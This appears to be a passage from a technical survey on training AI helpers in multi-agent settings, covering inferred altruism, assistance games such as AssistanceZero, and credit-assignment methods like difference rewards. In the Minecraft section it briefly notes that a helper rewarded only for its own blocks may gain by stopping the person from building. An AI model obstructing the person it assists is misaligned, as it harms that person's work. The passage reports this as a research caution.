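The condition is hard to check because it concerns the agents' true policies, and the observer has only a limited number of imperfect recordings. Sampling error alone can make two identical groups look different. The observer also may not know β and usually can't choose which agents work together. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore suggest using whatever groups are available and representing the remaining uncertainty with Bayesian inference. Their proof also assumes that the other agents' rewards vary between states. If Ben valued every state equally, Ana's concern for him would not affect her behaviour.

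### Random games and a kitchen

The researchers tested the idea in simulation. Their main method estimates each agent's policy from the demonstrations, then scores candidate rewards and altruism levels by how far those policies are from Boltzmann-rational responses to one another.

The first test used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players came from a pool of four agents, which allowed four different groups of three, and the observer received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error in estimating the altruism levels was 0.024. Two earlier methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

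The comparison is a little uneven, because the earlier methods received the same number of recordings but all from one group. On the other hand, they were given the true β. When the new method also used recordings from only one group, its error rose to 0.352, so the variety of groups accounts for much, but not all, of its advantage.

A second method, which computes the full equilibrium for every candidate reward, had an error of only 0.059 with a single group, a result that fits the theory less well. The theory allows for any reward function, but this method assumed in advance that rewards were between 0 and 1 and that some values were more likely than others. Those assumptions probably removed some of the ambiguity that extra groups would otherwise resolve. The method took 6,200 seconds with all four groups, compared with 384 for the main method, and was much less reliable in games with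 four players. In those games, the researchers found inference from a single group extremely difficult, while five groups substantially reduced the ambiguity. Adding more groups did not always help, because a fixed number of recordings then had to cover more of them.

In the second test, a helper acted on the inferred rewards. Each shift, two of three chefs make and deliver tomato soup in a simulated kitchen with 3,420 states. One chef's own reward comes from cooking, another's from delivering, and the third's from both. All three are slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, and they can get in each other's way, such as by blocking the pot. The observer received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair of chefs or divided among the three possible pairs.

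The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner. The AI acted on the inferred reward of the chef it replaced plus λ times the inferred reward of the remaining chef, with λ ranging from −8 to 8. The researchers measured how far the remaining chef's results differed from what that chef would have achieved with a partner that knew the true rewards.

| Method | Error in altruism levels | Error in own rewards | Error in the colleague's results |
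|---|---|---|---|
| Main method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

Even the two weaker methods estimated altruism with less than a tenth of the error from guessing. Their errors in estimating the chefs' own rewards, which a helper acts on, were much larger.

With MAMQL's rewards, raising the AI partner's λ did not improve its colleague's results and in some cases made them worse. A likely reason is that a higher λ gives more weight to everything in the colleague's inferred reward, including the mistakes. At λ = 8, an error of 0.1 in that reward counts as much as 0.8 of the AI's own reward. Suppose a chef blocks the pot out of resentment, and the observer concludes that the chef enjoys standing there. A very kind partner would leave the chef there and the soup would not get made, whereas a selfish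 partner would try to get past and cook. Choosing λ well is a separate problem, but no positive λ can correct a reward that describes the wrong goal.

### From simulated chefs to people

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated agents were in the equilibrium that the theory assumes, and their rewards had exactly the form the observer was looking for. The observer also knew the transition function. The researchers used the largest kitchen that fitted in their graphics processor's memory and left larger environments to future work. In the final test, the remaining chef dropped its resentment and pursued only its own reward, so the kitchen experiment didn't test how well the AI would have served a colleague who still held a grudge.

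A single λ doesn't fully capture people's concern for others. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for how people value payments to themselves and a stranger, and the one they selected has seven parameters. Most people gave the stranger's payment a positive weight but weighted their own about nine times as heavily, which would correspond to a λ of roughly 0.11 if nothing else mattered. But they also disliked inequality, especially when they were the ones ahead. Such a person looks much more generous when ahead than when behind. An observer who assumes a fixed λ will have to explain the difference some other way, probably by attributing to the person a goal they don't have. Intuition may also mislead the observer, since participants who predicted other people's choices initially expected them to mind being behind more than being ahead.

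Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that an agent's λ is the same whoever it is with. Their method depends on this, because changing partners is informative only if the agent's attitude stays the same. If Ana likes Ben and dislikes Carl, observing her with each new partner adds evidence but also another λ to estimate. They say they could relax the assumption, but they have not shown how many groups the observer would then need.

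The agents must also know each other's rewards. If Ana doesn't know that Ben wants the apple, she may walk past the switch, and the observer will conclude that she doesn't care about him. As she learns what he wants, her behaviour will change even though her λ stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results on learners suggest that the observer would find this difficult to handle unless her behaviour eventually stabilised.

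A less obvious assumption is that all the agents have the same β. As we saw, an observer can't distinguish a strong desire from a reliable way of acting on a weaker one. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers rewards and β together in zero-sum games, gets around this by fixing the overall size of the reward in advance. With several agents, a mistake about β leads to a mistake about altruism. Suppose Ana and Ben both have λ = 0.5, but Ben acts on his rewards only half as reliably as she does. An observer who assumes they are equally reliable will think that Ben's rewards are half their true size. To explain how much Ana does for him, it will have to put her λ at 1. Ben's concern for Ana will also look half as strong as it is, so the observer will put his λ at 0.25. It will conclude that Ana is much more altruistic than Ben, when he is only more erratic.

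### Varying the helper's own behaviour

When there is only one group to watch, a helper already working with the recipient can still create some variety by changing its own behaviour and observing the response. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studied this in two-player games where a leader commits to a policy and a Boltzmann-rational follower responds to it.

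Watching a follower respond to one fixed policy can provably fail to reveal what the follower wants, however long the observer watches. For example, a leader might pick each of two actions half the time. One follower wants to match the leader's action and another wants to avoid matching it, but both choose at random, so they look identical. Once the leader starts to favour one action, the two followers respond in opposite ways.

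Their algorithm therefore chooses the leader policies that should reveal most about the follower's reward. Each time the number of interactions quadruples, the leader's loss from not fully knowing that reward halves, and the researchers proved that no method can beat this rate by much. In a simulated contest between rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including methods that learned from players already in equilibrium.

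Each round of these games is a single choice, and the researchers describe games that unfold over time as an open problem. In the door game, a helper could step on and off the switch to see whether the recipient hurries through the open door or hangs back. But stepping off shuts out a recipient that may well want the apple, so the helper has to weigh learning what the recipient wants against helping it.

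## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

The methods described so far estimate what the recipient wants and then pass the estimate to a helper. An assistance game combines the two steps. In this game, a person and a helper receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward depends on. The unknown part, called θ, could stand for a choice between two fruits or the complete plan of a house.

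Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied a version in which the person has one goal from a finite list. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general definition. Their game is the list

⟨S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

where S, T and γ mean the same as in a Markov game. A_H and A_R are the actions of the human and the robot, Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and P₀ gives the probability of each value and each starting state. At every step, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

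The helper therefore again receives a copy of the person's reward, but it doesn't know what that reward is for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that this differs from adopting the person's wants as its own. A robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that they want coffee should bring them coffee, not get some for itself.

### Watching, asking, hedging and teaching

Suppose a recipient wants either an apple behind the left door or a pear behind the right one, with equal probability. The helper can open only one door. The correct door is worth 1, the wrong one is worth nothing, and γ is 0.95. The helper has several options:

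- Opening a door immediately is worth 0.5.
- Watching the recipient take one step first is worth 0.88 × 0.95, or about 0.84, if the recipient steps towards the fruit it wants 88 per cent of the time.
- Asking is worth 0.95, if the answer takes one step and is always right.
- Wedging both doors half open, so that the recipient can squeeze through either with some trouble, might be worth 0.7.

Here the helper should ask if it can and otherwise watch. If delay reduced the reward more, say with γ at 0.6, the half-open doors would be the best choice. The designer doesn't have to write a bonus for asking or a penalty for rash guesses, because the shared reward already reflects the effects of both.

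The person also gains by teaching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to work this way would infer only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

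In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. People who know that a helper is learning from them therefore have a reason to violate the assumptions that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes about their behaviour.

### From two players to one

A helper that can't see θ faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which part of the state is hidden. The helper keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible θ, and updates it as the person acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies for the person and the helper depends only on the current state and this belief.

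To find that pair, they imagine a single coordinator who chooses the robot's action and a rule specifying the person's action for each θ. The difficulty is that the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of possible goals, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. With five human actions and 20 goals, the coordinator has about 95 trillion rules to choose from at every step.

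Fern and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the person's policy in advance. The person becomes part of the environment, and only the helper makes decisions. But the simulated person then no longer adapts to the helper, so the model leaves out the person's incentive to teach.

Even this version is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. The proof uses a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, though real people's actions usually reveal more.

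Fern and colleagues found a much easier case, in which wrong help carries no penalty and the person always accepts useful help. The helper can offer whichever action suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each refusal at least halves the total probability of the remaining goals, so with 1,000 equally likely goals, the helper makes at most nine wrong offers.

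In one test, 12 graduate students used assistants of this general kind while moving through a grid of cells to collect things such as wood, food or gold. The students had to open a door to leave each cell, unless the assistant had already opened the right one. The assistant saved them 51 to 55 per cent of the fewest actions they could have needed alone, depending on the method. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

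When wrong help can do damage, a common shortcut is to estimate how good each action would be for every goal, then average those values, weighted by how likely each goal currently seems. This assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step, so it gives the helper no reason to ask a question. The helper can still hedge, though. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), an assistant that used this method kept both likely goals within reach when the quickest route to one would have cut off the other. An assistant that picked one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, was less safe. But in one set of problems, the inferred goals were inaccurate for a single problem, and there the averaging assistant failed while the random one sometimes helped by chance.

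All these methods become impractical when the hidden part is large. Averaging requires a separate plan for every goal, which is feasible for 20 goals but not for every house someone might build. The person's state of mind can make the hidden part even larger. *More Than Irrational* (2025) considers an assistant that reminds people of things they may have forgotten. The assistant has to track its beliefs about the person's memory, which can keep growing, and standard planning and learning algorithms often handle this poorly.

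### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier games had fewer than 20.

The setting is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and a helper share an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and only the person can see the plan of the house. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 actions when every location and block type is counted, although most are impossible at any given moment. Both players receive +1 for each correct placement or removal by either of them, and −1 for each incorrect one. The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study.

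Some help requires little knowledge of the plan. For example, a helper that sees the outline of a house can dig the foundation, but it needs precise information to add the final decorations.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Working alone with the plan visible, an agent trained with PPO completed 96 per cent of a house within five minutes. They then hid the plan from a helper and trained it alongside a human model, a simulated person who could see the plan. They tested each helper on 1,000 houses not used in training.

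| Helper | House completed by the pair | Human model's block actions | Helper's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Also rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Also given an extra training signal for block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO fails because the reward is too noisy. Much of the reward depends on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the person's plan sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the helper learns to do almost nothing.

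The researchers' attempts to fix this brought back the manual tuning that an assistance game might seem to avoid. Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks makes the signal clearer, but the game is no longer cooperative. The researchers warn that such a helper may gain by stopping the person from building, so that it can place the blocks itself. They tried 21 combinations of training settings, and the helper's contribution ranged from 7.2 to −14.4 per cent, so the worst helper did considerable damage.

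### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero plans by tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well. The search relies on rules that determine what each move leads to and when a player has won. A helper in an assistance game is given neither the person's next action nor the reward, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

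Its neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs. It suggests actions, estimates the total future reward, gives a probability for each block type at every location in the hidden plan, and predicts the person's next action. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a helper action that looks promising or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction and work out the resulting state.
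3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate of future reward to update the value of the actions that led there.

Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a location should contain wood and a 30 per cent chance that it should stay empty. Placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance of wood were only 40 per cent, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the helper would do better to work elsewhere until the person reveals more.

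After each batch of games, the researchers train the network to suggest the actions that the search favoured and to predict the rewards, plans and human actions that occurred. They can train it on the plans because the simulator has access to them, even though the helper doesn't. An additional term limits how closely the network fits its predictions to the latest houses. In a smaller test, removing this term reduced the helper's contribution from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent. Removing the network's memory reduced it to about zero, as one might expect, because the helper has to infer the plan from the person's earlier actions.

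AssistanceZero's search seems to help mainly by giving the network better actions to learn from. AssistanceZero did just as well when the search was switched off after training, so the improvement doesn't come merely from extra computation before each action. Prediction alone doesn't explain it either, because some PPO helpers were also trained to predict the plan, and the best PPO helper wasn't one of them.

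### The simulated person

A helper learns whatever works with its model of a human, so a poor model can make it useless to real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. They had recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player who couldn't see the plan.

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed in 10 minutes |
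|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which is roughly Boltzmann-rational, was the worst at predicting what people did. Both models trained purely on reward also built much faster than people. The imitation model predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated, so it fell far behind. The combined model uses tree search to look for rewarding actions while staying close to the imitation model.

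The researchers then paired helpers trained on each model with all the other models. Helpers trained on the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained on the combined models did best. Here, an error in the behavioural model harms the helper's performance rather than an inferred reward.

The combined model also needed tuning, through a number that sets how closely it follows the imitation model. At 10, the simulated person completed 60 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. At 50, it completed 36 per cent. The researchers chose 30, which gave 44 per cent. The designer now has to adjust the simulated person's competence instead of a bonus for helpful acts.

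### Sixteen people and their houses

For the final comparison, the researchers trained AssistanceZero with the combined model. They also built an autocomplete-like helper by training it to predict human actions without seeing the plan, then fine-tuning it on recordings of the experienced player. With the simulated person, the fine-tuned helper contributed 2.9 per cent of the house and AssistanceZero contributed 26.0 per cent. The simulated person needed 245 block actions alone, 241 with the fine-tuned helper and 179 with AssistanceZero.

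The fine-tuned helper had only the assisted half of the 18 sessions to imitate, so a shortage of examples may explain some of the gap. The researchers did search 540 combinations of settings for the best version. They didn't test training on human ratings, partly because it is hard to judge an action, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round alone, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned helper, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human. The order of these four rounds varied between participants to balance out the effects of practice. Nobody told them which helper they had.

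Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They also had to place and break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

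The study is small, but it tests whether a helper trained with a simulated person is useful to a real one, which simulations alone can't test. It also suggests that people will teach a helper even when its training didn't account for teaching. The simulated person chose its actions as though the helper did nothing, but participants' corrections still gave the helper the information it needed.

### What the designer still has to supply

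AssistanceZero doesn't need to be told in advance which house a person wants. It learned to dig foundations and undo mistakes from the shared reward for correct blocks, without a separate reward for either behavior.

Moving the method to another task would take a lot of work. Someone has to assemble a realistic range of goals, because the helper's guesses depend on the goals it was trained on. The test houses were new to the helper but came from the same collection as the training houses, so we don't know how it would help someone build a bridge. Someone also has to define a reward that a computer can calculate for every goal. Counting correct blocks is easy, but there is no equivalent count for a comfortable evening or a well-planned holiday. The human model requires recordings of people doing the task and a simulator fast enough for training. The simulator in this study ran about 100 times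 faster than Minecraft.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language models could provide much of this for chat assistants. Written task descriptions would serve as goals, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This could make the goals, simulated users and judgments much easier to produce, but the assistant would still depend on the quality of each.

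More data won't always resolve the uncertainty, because several rewards can fit the same behavior, just as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But a helper that accounts for its uncertainty can at least hedge between the remaining goals.

### When can a helper succeed provably?

Two papers from July 2026 describe assistance games that can be solved efficiently. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies games in which a single human action can reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a column of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

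Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20 per cent, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. Someone who ignored the robot would always start there if they wanted A, but only half the time if they wanted B, because B can be built in either order. Ordinary inference therefore raises the probability of A only to 33 per cent, and the robot puts the last block on top, completing B. Whenever the initial probability of A is below one third, the person has no way to stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

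Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person anticipates this reasoning. Someone who wants B should place the top block first, because only B has a block there and the robot will then know what to add. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants A. Signaling B this way adds no work, since B takes the same two blocks in either order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game whenever each goal has its own signal that adds no work.

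The proof assumes that both players know the initial probabilities and that the person is almost perfectly rational. In the example above, if the person imagines a robot with a β of 1, the paper's formulas give A a probability of 95 per cent when the person's own β is 10, but only 42 per cent when it is 2, so the robot still builds B. Assuming near-perfect rationality can also make the robot build the wrong shape. Someone who wants B but gives no thought to the robot will start at the side half the time, and a robot that is certain of its interpretation will then build A. The researchers tested the method on this two-shape example, without human participants. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals, which rules out anything like the Minecraft houses.

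*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many short rounds. In each round, the person acts on their current preference, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. The paper gives learning algorithms for both players that, in the long run, earn the pair at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about computational complexity (that RP and NP differ) is wrong.

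Learning can be slow. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63 per cent mark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code the person can use to communicate a strategy to the assistant through their actions, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and the same improvement takes about 100 times as many rounds.

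This assistant needs only its own set of actions and the reward after each round, not a human model or a list of goals. But the reward depends on the person's hidden preference, so the person would have to report the reward or the assistant would need some way to measure it. The person must also follow the researchers' algorithm, which is a lot to ask of a real user. The guarantee allows preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant, so it doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want. It also doesn't cover longer tasks with a single goal, such as building a house, which the researchers leave as an open problem.

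## Learning to help when the goal is known but the reward is rare

In a simulator, the designer can often give the helper a copy of the recipient's reward, so the helper doesn't have to infer what the recipient wants. The helper may still fail to learn because the reward comes too rarely, too late, or mixed up with the effects of everyone else's actions. In the Minecraft experiment, for example, the PPO helpers received the correct reward but learned to do almost nothing.

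### Waiting for the first reward

Suppose the helper in the door game has reached the switch, and the recipient needs the door to stay open for four steps. The helper gets no reward to learn from until the recipient gets through. An untrained helper picks among its five actions at random, and only staying still keeps it on the switch, so it stays there for all four steps with probability (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. For eight steps, the probability is 1 in 390,625.

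The real door game is small enough for a helper to find the reward by luck. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained their helpers for 300,000 steps, or 12,000 episodes of 25 steps each. With one chance per episode, a helper acting at random would take the four correct steps in a row about 19 times. Their comparison helper, which received the recipient's own reward, always learned to open the door. Luck would not be enough for a task that needed ten correct actions in a row, since a random helper would get them right about once in 10 million attempts.

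When the reward arrives, it comes after the helpful act. The apple lies two cells beyond the door, and by the time the recipient reaches it, the helper may have wandered off the switch. This creates a credit assignment problem: the learning algorithm has to determine which earlier actions led to the reward and, with several agents, who took them.

### Three helpers in a game of tag

A copied reward fails most clearly in Tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues' most complicated task. Three adversaries chase a recipient around an open area with obstacles. The recipient loses 10 points when an adversary catches it and a smaller amount for leaving the area. The researchers first trained these four agents and froze their policies, then added three helpers that could get in the adversaries' way but that the other agents couldn't see.

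They trained each kind of helper five times with different random seeds, then counted captures over 500 episodes. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages:

| Helpers | Captures per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Moving at random | 7.12 |
| Penalised only for leaving the area | 6.80 |
| Given the recipient's own reward | 6.94 |
| Given the recipient's own reward and the boundary penalty | 6.80 |
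| Given a signal based on the recipient's options and the boundary penalty | 2.87 |

The published version revised the last two figures, but helpers with the options-based signal still did best. That signal measures how evenly the recipient's policy spreads probability over the available moves, on the assumption that a cornered recipient has few moves worth making.

Helpers that knew exactly what the recipient wanted were about as useful as helpers moving at random. The standard deviation between runs was mostly around 1 capture, so the first five rows hardly differ.

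Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the options-based signal worked better because it was dense, giving the helpers a new value at every step, whereas the recipient's reward contained a large penalty only at a capture. This is plausible, but captures were not especially rare. If the test episodes lasted 25 steps, like the training episodes, an adversary caught the recipient about once every three or four steps. The helpers probably had more trouble learning how their own movements affected captures, since most captures would have happened whether a given helper moved left or right, and all three helpers received the same −10.

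The winning helpers also had the advantage of the boundary penalty, so the fair comparison is with the fifth row rather than the fourth, although this makes little difference in the 2021 figures. More importantly, the researchers computed their signal directly from the recipient's policy, training five versions of the recipient's network and taking the median to reduce noise. Outside a simulator, a helper would have to estimate that policy from the recipient's behavior.

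Nobody tried a shaped version of the recipient's reward, such as a small penalty that grows as the nearest adversary approaches, which would also have given the helpers a signal at every step. Without one, the experiment compares a dense signal with a sparse one at least as much as it compares options with rewards. The amount of training may also matter. The researchers slowed down the recipient and two of the adversaries, and started the helpers near the recipient, so that differences would show up in less than a day of training. All the groups had the same changes, but we don't know whether the helpers with the copied reward would have caught up with more training.

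In the same paper's simpler tasks, training the helper on the recipient's own reward worked well. In the foraging game, helpers with this copied reward did about as well as helpers with the options-based signal. In another task, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the kinds. The consumers' attempts to use a resource failed 34 per cent of the time when the helper acted at random, 8 per cent when it had trained on their rewards, and 7 to 8 per cent when it had trained on the options-based signals. A copied reward can fail, as it did in Tag, but that result doesn't show that it usually will.

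### Hints along the way

Potential-based shaping is the standard remedy for a late reward. With the potential described earlier, the helper loses much more by stepping off the switch than by staying on it. A helper that has barely begun to learn will therefore tend to stay there, so it no longer needs luck to hold the door open for four steps.

But the designer has to supply the potential, and this one works only because the designer already knew that the switch opens the door. In Tag, no single place is the right one for a helper to stand. A designer could use the recipient's distance from the nearest adversary as the potential, but a recipient trapped in a corner may be far from every adversary and still have nowhere to go. A poor potential can't change which policy is best, but it can steer the helper toward the wrong behavior for much of its training.

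Shaping also doesn't necessarily distinguish the helpers' individual contributions. If the potential depends only on the positions of the recipient and the adversaries, all three helpers in Tag receive the same shaping reward, including any that did nothing.

### Difference rewards

In 1999, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a reward that deals with this second problem. Each agent receives the difference it made to the group:

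D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

Here G is the total reward the agents are trying to increase. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) explains that the subtraction removes much of the noise from the other agents' actions.

Suppose the adversaries in Tag catch the recipient 7 times in an episode, and G is minus the number of captures. Without helper A there would have been 9 captures, without helper B still 7, and without helper C only 6. A copied reward gives each helper −7. The difference rewards are

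- A: −7 − (−9) = +2
- B: −7 − (−7) = 0
- C: −7 − (−6) = −1

A now has a reason to carry on, and C has a reason to get out of the way.

But difference rewards depend on knowing how an episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, note that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same moment and try again. The designer also has to choose a default action to stand in for the missing agent, and a careless choice can remove the signal. If the default in the door game is to stay still, a helper already on the switch gets no credit for staying there, because its action is the same as the default. The aristocrat utility instead compares the agent's action with the average over all the actions its current policy might have taken.

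Neither version helps if the comparison covers too short a time. Difference rewards often compare rewards over a single step. In the door game, the recipient earns its reward at the apple, after it has passed the door and no longer needs the helper. The one-step difference is therefore zero throughout, even for a perfect helper. Castellini and colleagues argue that their version leaves the average learning update unchanged, but their proof assumes that the term they subtract doesn't depend on the agent's action. That assumption fails here because opening the door changes which states come later. To credit the helper, the simulator has to replay the game until the recipient reaches the apple.

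### A fire that can be replayed

Difference rewards work well when actions have immediate effects and the simulator can return to an earlier state. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested them on eight simulated firefighting units, a mix of hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. All eight share a goal, so this tests credit assignment rather than altruism. After each step, the simulator replays that step without one unit's firefighting and credits the unit with the burning it prevented.

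Moghaddasi trained the units eight times with each of four kinds of feedback and scored them by how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower scores are better.

| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The same reward for every unit | 26.6% |
| A reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference rewards from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

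Difference rewards beat each alternative in all eight pairs of matched runs. The second row shows an event reward of the kind described earlier. It helped, but it also rewarded units for work that saved nothing, such as wetting a cell another unit had already wetted.

The method in the last row matters most outside simulators, where nobody can rerun events. In the style of COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), it trains a network called a critic to predict the team's total reward for each action an agent might take. An agent's credit is the prediction for its actual action minus the average prediction over its policy. Moghaddasi's critics explained 91 to 95 per cent of the variation in total reward, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

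The two findings are compatible because chance affects a fire much more than any one unit does. Suppose the total varies by 100 from one fire to the next, and a unit's choice changes it by 1. A critic that is off by 5 predicts the total well, but its error is five times the effect it is supposed to measure. Even exact replay has this problem unless both versions of a step use the same random events. In an earlier version of the simulator, separate random draws made the credit's variance 934 times larger, and nearly half the samples wrongly indicated that firefighting had made the fire worse.

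Learning the reward function may be easier than learning to predict the total reward, because the reward function doesn't change as the agents learn. Castellini and colleagues proposed a network that predicts only the immediate reward. They report that their methods can significantly outperform other policy-gradient methods, particularly with more agents. But in the door game, an accurate prediction of the immediate reward would again give the helper zero credit.

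Removing an agent can also create a situation that the others have never faced. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each write about one region of a medical image and another combines their text. When the researchers removed one agent's text, the result depended partly on how well the combining agent coped without it. The same problem would arise with a recipient that has come to rely on a helper, because its performance without the helper would partly reflect how unused it is to working alone.

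Difference rewards are also weak when agents have to act together. Suppose two helpers must hold a heavy gate open for the recipient, and only one has turned up. Removing that helper changes nothing, so it earns zero and has no reason to keep coming. Moghaddasi mentions an older method, D++, that adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the score changes. A copy of the first helper would open the gate, which shows that turning up is worthwhile. Learned estimates also need to account for agents' combined actions. *COSAC* (2026) studies a small game in which the reward depends on the combination of two agents' choices. A model that added separate contributions from each agent explained 18 per cent of the variation in rewards, and including terms for the pair raised this to 64 per cent. However, the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 1 with two agents to 28 with eight.

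### Hidden gifts

Standard algorithms can fail even on a task with only two agents, where helping doesn't reduce the helper's reward. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) placed two agents on a four-by-four grid, each with its own locked door. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and both agents earn another 1 once both doors are open. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it must drop it for the other.

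Each agent sees only the nine cells around it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already held it and left it there. Malenfant and Richards call such an act a hidden gift, and compare it to a neighbour leaving a parking space free while you are out.

Once an agent has opened its door, it no longer needs the key. It loses nothing by dropping the key, but it earns a reward for doing so only if the partner then finds the key and reaches its own door within the episode's 150 steps. If a half-trained partner succeeds one time in 20, dropping the key earns 0.05 on average, a tenth of the reward for opening one's own door. The partner also gets little practice while the first agent keeps the key.

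The researchers tested nine algorithms, running each ten times with 32 copies of the task in parallel for 10,000 episodes. In the basic version, all nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random, which rarely succeed. Four of them (VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN) entirely stopped dropping the key. MAPPO, the algorithm that Moghaddasi used, learned to open individual doors but almost never gave up the key. COMA also failed, although it is designed to work out each agent's contribution.

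Performance did not recover when the researchers gave four of the algorithms signals for whether their door was open and whether they held the key. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the agents couldn't tell when to drop the key. Dropping the key before using it forfeits a reward of 0.5, so an agent that can't tell whether it has already used the key may learn never to drop it.

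Telling each agent its own last action helped, but only with one algorithm, an ordinary policy gradient method that makes actions more likely when good results follow them. Its network had a memory, so it could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. The order of events seems essential. Agents that received their last eight actions learned the task, but when the researchers shuffled them, success fell almost to zero. The more elaborate algorithms still failed when given the last action, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

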